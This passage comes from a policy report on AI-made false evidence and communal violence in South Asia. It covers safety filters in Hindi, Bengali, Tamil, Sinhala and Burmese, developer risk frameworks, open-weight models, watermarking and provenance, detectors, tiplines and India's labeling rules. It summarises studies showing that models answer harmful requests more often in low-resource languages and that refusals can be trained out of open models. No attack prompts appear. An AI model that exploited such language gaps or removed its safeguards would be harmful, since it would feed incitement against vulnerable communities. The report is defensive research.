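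Someone would also have to decide when the strict period starts. Governments know about unrest early, but they might call a peaceful protest unrest to silence it. Miner found that Indian internet shutdowns fit a strategy of targeting opponents. A company could instead rely on its own staff and local fact-checkers, publish each decision and let it expire automatically. This process would still be too slow for some attacks. At Rainpada, less than two hours passed between the first questions and the storming of the council office. The violence after the Cumilla accusation lasted six days, long enough for a temporary rule to matter.

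### Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Sinhala and Burmese

All these calculations assume that the filter works equally well in every language. That is doubtful, because developers have far more text to train on in English and more staff who can check the English results. Facebook had a similar problem in the 2010s, when it had too few moderators who could read Sinhala or Burmese.

In the best-known measurement, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues put the same harmful questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in ten languages. The models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in the languages with the least training data, including Bengali, as in those with the most. Today's models are much better at Bengali in general, and their safety has probably improved too, but the 2023 results can't show by how much.

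More recent work suggests that the gap has narrowed less than it should have. In 2025, Singapore's government reported on a red-teaming exercise in which testers from nine Asian countries, including India, tried to provoke AI into giving bad answers. They got more biased answers in regional languages, including Hindi, than in English, although they may have tried harder in their own languages. The exercise examined stereotypes, which can contribute to a hostile story, but it did not test requests for incitement. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers and found that most focus on English and that even other widely spoken languages are rarely studied on their own.

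Ready-made filters also have uneven language coverage. Meta listed eight supported languages for Llama Guard 4, the safety classifier it released in 2025. They included Hindi but not Bengali, Tamil, Sinhala or Burmese. A small company in Dhaka or Colombo that added this filter to its product could get much weaker protection than it expected. None of this work provides a figure for incitement in Tamil, Sinhala or Burmese, and Meta's scorecard for Muse Spark doesn't separate its results by language.

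If a weaker filter caught 60 per cent of harmful requests in the invented district instead of 90, it would catch 12 of the 20 rather than 18. It might also flag more harmless requests, because the meaning of many phrases depends on who uses them, as with the phrase in praise of Ram that Schutte and colleagues studied. Blocking that phrase would insult millions of Hindus, but always ignoring it would lose a useful clue. Veiled posts like those by Mahason Balakaya would be even harder to classify.

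A useful test would have native speakers of each of the five languages write paired requests about the same event, one harmful and one legitimate. Translating an English test would miss local slurs, mixed scripts and accusations that nobody makes in English. Testers would report how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones, and would keep the harmful examples private.

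### Manipulation in company safety frameworks

Large developers also publish safety frameworks that set out how they handle their models' most severe risks. Many now include manipulation, largely because of the European Union. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do, by using persuasion, deception or personal targeting on large populations or powerful decision-makers.

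The effect is visible in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. The December 2025 version had two broad categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The June 2026 version adds harmful manipulation, a term it attributes to the EU code. xAI explains how it addresses the other three risks in separate sections, but there is no such section for manipulation.

Other developers differ on whether their risk frameworks cover manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added it that September, and in April 2026 introduced lower capability levels in some areas to identify less extreme risks sooner. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also treats persuasion and manipulation as one of five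 critical dimensions. Meta limits its framework to chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and deals with violent or hateful content separately. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks in April 2025 and said it would handle it through its usage rules.

These frameworks would probably not have changed any of the attacks in South Asia. Developers use them to assess whether a model is dangerously good at changing minds on a huge scale, usually through conversation. A false picture that reaches a thousand people in one hamlet requires little persuasive skill from the model, and the death toll would be far below what developers count as catastrophic. Ordinary content rules are therefore the more important safeguard against mob violence, though outside evaluators give them less attention. The frameworks may matter more for long campaigns that build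 a hostile story, if developers look for them.

### Open-weight models and old footage

All five layers depend on the company running the model. People who download an open-weight model can skip the checks on prompts and outputs and weaken the refusals with further training, and they have no account for the company to review. Meta forbids using Llama 3 to create disinformation or incite violence, but it can't see what happens on other people's computers. It asks people to report violations by email.

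Meta's researchers tested how well models could carry out social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. They compared Muse Spark with the open models DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3, but left out the closed competitors because those refused too often to produce a useful score. Muse Spark scored 57.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 54.0, so in this test an open model was nearly as capable as Muse Spark.

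Companies can change which models they release. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary, unlike Llama, though Mark Zuckerberg promised new open models later. But nobody can withdraw the models already in circulation, and these are good enough to make a short clip or a convincing voice note, which only has to seem real for a few seconds on a small screen.

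The availability of open models is the main limit on refusals, but refusals are still useful. Running an open model takes some skill, access to a suitable computer, and advance planning. The person who made a scene in the phone repair shop at Ramu, or a neighbour with a grudge, is more likely to use whatever app is already on the phone. The operator who sold courses on political posts taught his students to use ChatGPT, a commercial product. Refusals by popular services can make the task harder for such people and perhaps delay them by an evening, but they would hardly affect a careful organizer with weeks to prepare. Open models also have defensive uses, since a fact-checking group can run one cheaply in its own language without sending private messages to a foreign company.

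Refusals also have no effect on recycled footage and photographs, because people can trim an old clip or add a false caption without using an AI model. At best, refusals reduce the supply of new false evidence about a particular place.

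## Watermarks, origin records and detection

Refusals will not stop every false picture, so some safeguards have to work after someone has made one. A developer can hide a watermark in everything its model produces, or attach a signed record of a file's history. Either can show that a picture came from a particular AI tool, but only if it is still in the file when someone checks.

### How SynthID marks a picture

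SynthID is a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that they trained together. The encoder takes a finished picture and changes its pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see. The decoder examines a picture and gives it a score for how likely it is to contain the pattern. During training, the researchers altered pictures at random before the decoder received them, so that the networks would settle on a pattern that survives everyday changes. In simplified form, the goal was:

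fewest decoder errors on τ(f(x)) and τ(x), while d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, f(x) is the watermarked copy, and τ is a random edit such as compression. The decoder should detect a watermark in the edited copy but not in the edited original. The visible difference d between x and f(x) must stay below a limit ε. A higher limit would make the watermark more resistant to edits but easier to see.

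Someone then has to choose the threshold score at which the detector reports a watermark. A lower threshold catches more AI-made pictures but also flags more real ones. In their tests, Gowal and colleagues chose a threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged an average of one in 1,000 unmarked pictures.

As with filters on requests, even rare false flags matter if few pictures are AI-made. Suppose fact-checkers scan 1,000 forwarded pictures and five have a watermark, about the share of AI-made items in Garimella's 2023 study of rural India. The detector would find those five and wrongly flag about one other, so about one flag in six would be wrong. If 240 of the pictures had a watermark, only about one flag in 300 would be wrong.

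A watermark shows only that an AI tool made or edited a file, though many people will assume it shows more. The file may be a real photograph that somebody sharpened with AI. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector.

### How a signed origin record works

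The main standard for origin records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others launched in 2021. Companies often call the records Content Credentials. A tool that follows the standard makes one in three steps, and a checker then reads it:

1. The tool writes down how and when it made the file.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds this to the record.
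3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. The checker calculates the hash again and tests the signature against the company's public certificate.

If the hash and the signature both match, the checker knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the picture since. The signature is either valid or not, so the checker has no threshold to choose. But *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that a valid record does not prove that the content is true. A phone could have correctly signed the genuine video from the Cumilla shrine.

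Origin records can also help defend real footage against claims that it is AI-generated. Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone to add them to photographs in its own camera app, and the company was extending them to video on several Pixel models in May 2026, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. A bystander who filmed a lynching on such a phone could give police the original file and show that it came from a camera, but few people in a hamlet like Rainpada are likely to own one yet.

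### From the generator to a village group

Suppose an AI tool makes a realistic picture of a burning shop and adds a signed record and a SynthID watermark. Someone then sends a screenshot of the picture to a village WhatsApp group.

| Stage | Signed record | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The tool saves the picture | Present | Present |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost, because a screenshot is a new file | Usually survives |
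| WhatsApp compresses the picture | Lost | Very likely survives |
| Several people forward it | Lost | Very likely survives, since a forward normally passes on the same file |
| Someone saves it, adds a caption and sends it again | Lost | Probably survives, but each change adds some risk |

The record would often have disappeared even without the screenshot. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that social media platforms routinely strip such data from uploaded files. One proposed remedy is to use the watermark to find a stored copy of the record.

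The best figures for the watermark come from Gowal and colleagues, who applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 photographs. The detector found the watermark in 99.99 per cent of pictures after compression and similar losses of quality. After combinations of edits, it found the watermark in 99.96 per cent of pictures when the edits varied randomly in strength and 98.06 per cent when they were at their harshest. These are Google's own tests of a version it offers to partners, and the researchers simulated the edits, so detection could be somewhat less reliable for pictures that have circulated on WhatsApp. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports one case in which a copy of a Google-made image had changed too much for the detector to find the watermark.

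A hoax in the United States provides some evidence that watermarks can survive ordinary sharing. In July 2026 a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital spread across several platforms, partly as screenshots. Its SynthID watermark was still readable, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, and the fact-checking site Snopes used it to identify the picture as AI-made.

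Other watermarks can be much weaker. Gowal and colleagues tested seven against the same harshest combinations of edits, and detection rates ranged from about 4 to 56 per cent. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. EBU Spotlight cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after cropping.

### What fact-checkers can detect

In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI announced on May 19, 2026 that it would add SynthID to images from ChatGPT and its other tools. At the same time, Google named two other new partners, the South Korean technology company Kakao and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Nvidia had already joined in 2025, according to Google (2026), and its agreement covers video from its Cosmos models.

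OpenAI's decision probably mattered most for false rumors, because so many people already use ChatGPT. Checking also became easier in October, when Google opened a separate detection site to everyone. Until then, most people had to ask Google's Gemini chatbot. The site covers both Google's AI and its partners' tools, according to *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026).

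| Detector | Whose content it recognizes | File types | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google and partners | Images, video | Has flagged apparently real images |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Images, audio | Does not accept video |
| Meta | Meta | Images, video, audio | Missed some cropped images |
| TikTok | Apps from its developer, ByteDance | Images, video | Little independent testing so far |
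| Nvidia | Many video generators | Video | Mixed results in EBU Spotlight's trial |

Nvidia's detector is the only one in the table that does not need a watermark. It checks for statistical traces that AI generators often leave in video, so it could in principle detect a clip from an open-weight model. Because it relies on these traces, its results cannot be as certain as those of a watermark detector.

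Chatbots' answers about watermarks have been less reliable than the watermarks themselves. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) showed Gemini the same picture three times, which the White House had altered to make an arrested activist appear to be sobbing. Gemini first linked the picture to Google's AI, then called it authentic, then answered that Google's AI had not made it. That July, Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that when users uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini repeated its result for the first file, a fault Google has since fixed. Police who relied on Gemini during a riot before the fix could have dismissed a real video because they had checked a fake one first in the same chat.

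Fact-checkers often remain unsure whether AI was involved. In the Full Fact study, they were certain that it was in 33 of 112 cases (29 per cent). Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues inferred this certainty from the wording of each published check because Full Fact had not recorded it. All the checks date from before April 2026, and OpenAI's images did not yet have SynthID at that time, so fact-checkers are probably certain in a larger share of newer cases.

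### What a missing watermark means

A detector may find no watermark in a picture because the picture is real, because the tool that made it doesn't add one, because the watermark is too damaged to read, or because the detector looks for a different company's mark. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes marking as growing but still limited, and most common for images. People who run an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. OpenAI's checker therefore draws no conclusion when it finds nothing.

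Suppose fact-checkers have 200 pictures, 100 of them AI-made, and a detector finds a watermark in 40 of the AI-made ones. Of the 160 pictures with no detected watermark, 60 are AI-made. Finding no watermark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent, which is not enough to justify telling a frightened village that the picture is real.

Recycled footage makes the problem worse. The clip from Karachi and the photograph of the dead Syrian children would have passed any AI watermark test, since cameras recorded them. If a tool reports only "no AI detected", people could take this as official confirmation of the false caption. To be useful, the result also has to state that the tool can't determine where or when a picture was taken.

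Some researchers want every file to have an origin record, so that a file without one becomes suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that this works only if real content carries records too. In South Asia, treating missing records as suspicious would mean distrusting almost every video from an ordinary phone, including videos people take of attacks on their own homes.

### Voice recordings

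Audio is the hardest kind of false evidence to check. A picture may contain a shop sign or a shadow that does not fit the story, and a search engine may find the original. A voice note recorded indoors has few such clues. WhatsApp also compresses speech heavily, which removes some of the detail that experts listen for.

Audio watermarks arrived later than image watermarks. OpenAI added SynthID to its audio only on July 31, 2026. The robustness figures from Gowal and colleagues cover only images, so they do not show how well an audio watermark survives being sent over WhatsApp. For a recording like the one about 123 kidnapped girls in Pune, the quickest check is probably still to phone the people who would know, as long as the recording names a place or a police station.

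### Labels on offensive pictures

When a picture is labeled as AI-made, people can learn that the event it shows may never have happened. The label does little to calm people who are offended by the picture itself, as the crowds in Vadodara and Nasirnagar were.

Rasraj Das would have benefited more if police had quickly established who made and posted the picture. The public detectors can't do this. A sample result in OpenAI's technical documentation gives the company, the model and the time of creation, but not the user. The time could be useful if it shows that a picture predates the event it supposedly records, but it comes from the signed record, which a screenshot removes.

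### How much time there is

Software can check a file for a watermark almost at once, and OpenAI's service returns the answer within a single request. Human fact-checking is much slower, however. Shahi and Hale (2025) found in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* that Indian fact-checkers generally needed a couple of days to debunk a new claim and send the result to the person who had asked.

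| Attack | Time available | Enough for a two-day check? |
|---|---|---|
| Ramu, 2012 | 11 days after somebody tagged Uttam Barua | Yes |
| Rainpada, 2018 | Months of general warnings, but under two hours after villagers began to question the men | Only for the general rumor |
| Borhanuddin, 2019 | Two days after Baidya reported the hacking | Barely |
| Cumilla, 2021 | A few hours | No |
| The Daily Star, 2025 | Four minutes after Hossain sent people there | No |

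None of these attacks relied on AI, so a watermark detector would have found nothing. If the false evidence had been a watermarked picture, an automatic check would have been fast enough in most cases. But someone would still have had to submit the picture, and the result would have had to reach people willing to believe it.

### WhatsApp tiplines and the Deepfakes Analysis Unit

A tipline is a WhatsApp number where people can forward messages they doubt. If fact-checkers have already reviewed the claim, software can reply immediately. Otherwise a person investigates. WhatsApp cannot scan private groups for false pictures, but a group member can choose to forward one to a tipline, which makes the tipline a practical place to put a detector. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let organisations build its watermark check into their own systems.

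The best evidence on how early tiplines receive viral claims comes from India's 2019 general election. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* compared messages sent to one tipline with messages in large public WhatsApp groups. About 80 per cent of the most-shared tenth of images reached the tipline first, compared with about half of images overall. The tipline also received 67 per cent of the images shared more than 100 times, but only 23 per cent of the texts shared that often.

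These results are encouraging, but "first" means before the image appeared in the public groups the researchers could see. It may already have spread through many private groups. The tipline also had national publicity during an election, when people were unusually alert to political lies. A rumor confined to a few villages might produce no tips.

Tiplines also receive many tips they cannot use. In the 2021 data, about 66 per cent were outside the fact-checkers' scope or lacked the information needed to reach a verdict. During a panic, staff would have to find the urgent warnings among these. An automatic watermark check could help them sort pictures, provided they did not give unmarked ones the lowest priority.

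India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit specialises in synthetic media. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers and publishers, opened the unit's tipline in March 2024 with support from Meta. People can send it audio and video in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu. Staff examine each clip, run it through several detection tools and consult outside forensic experts on difficult cases. This approach suits voice notes because a single detector is rarely enough for them. But the original four languages did not include Bengali or Marathi, the language of the warning about men near Sakri. The two tipline studies used data from 2019 and 2021, before this tipline opened, so they don't show how quickly the unit works.

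The person who sent the tip can then take the answer back to the group. Shahi and Hale cite earlier research in which WhatsApp users readily shared corrections they had received from people close to them. A correction from a cousin may therefore be more effective than the same text from the police because it comes from someone close, which is also what made the cousin's warning convincing.

The check could also run on each phone. The 2019 study estimates that phones could recognize up to 40 per cent of the shares of potential misinformation in public groups by comparing messages with a list of known falsehoods, without weakening encryption. This would work for old clips such as the one from Karachi. Checking for watermarks this way is riskier, because a decoder on everyone's phone is easier to study and defeat than one a tipline keeps on a server.

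### India's labeling and removal rules

India's rules on synthetic media took effect on February 20, 2026. They cover audio, images and video that people could mistake for a real person or event, and exempt routine editing. Services that let users make such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed lasting data about its origin. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic uploads. An October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least a tenth of a picture, but the government dropped that minimum.

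The same rules cut the deadline for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three hours after a court order or government notice. The deadline applies to real footage as well as synthetic media.

Labels will probably most affect people who openly make AI content for money or attention, since they use ordinary apps and could lose their accounts. Someone fabricating an accusation has a strong reason to lie about using AI, and WhatsApp cannot check what users declare because it cannot read their private messages. Labels may also make unlabelled material more convincing. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. Recycled footage would seem more credible in the same way, because the law gives nobody a reason to label it as synthetic.

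The three-hour deadline is more relevant to a riot, but it starts only when an official or a court acts. That would have been too late at Rainpada. In Cumilla, where the violence lasted six days, fast removal might have reduced the violence's spread to other districts. Yet one of the most widely shared posts there was a video of a real protest, which people had good reasons to see.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that three hours leaves no time for meaningful human review and pushes companies to remove too much. The objection is strong for communal violence, where officials are often a party to the dispute. The day after houses burned in Narail, Bangladeshi police dismissed videos of attacks on homes as old or AI-made. If Indian police sent a company a notice making a similar claim, its staff would have three hours to discover the mistake, and the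 company would risk losing its legal protection if it refused to comply. Deleting the footage would be safer for the company, even if it was a family's only evidence of an attack.

A better rule would keep the short deadline for clips that could lead to an attack within hours, but require the official to identify each clip and explain what is false about it. The company could hide the clip but keep a copy, and an independent body could review the order within a day or two. Wrongly removed evidence could still be recovered, but people trying to warn their neighbours would have lost that time.
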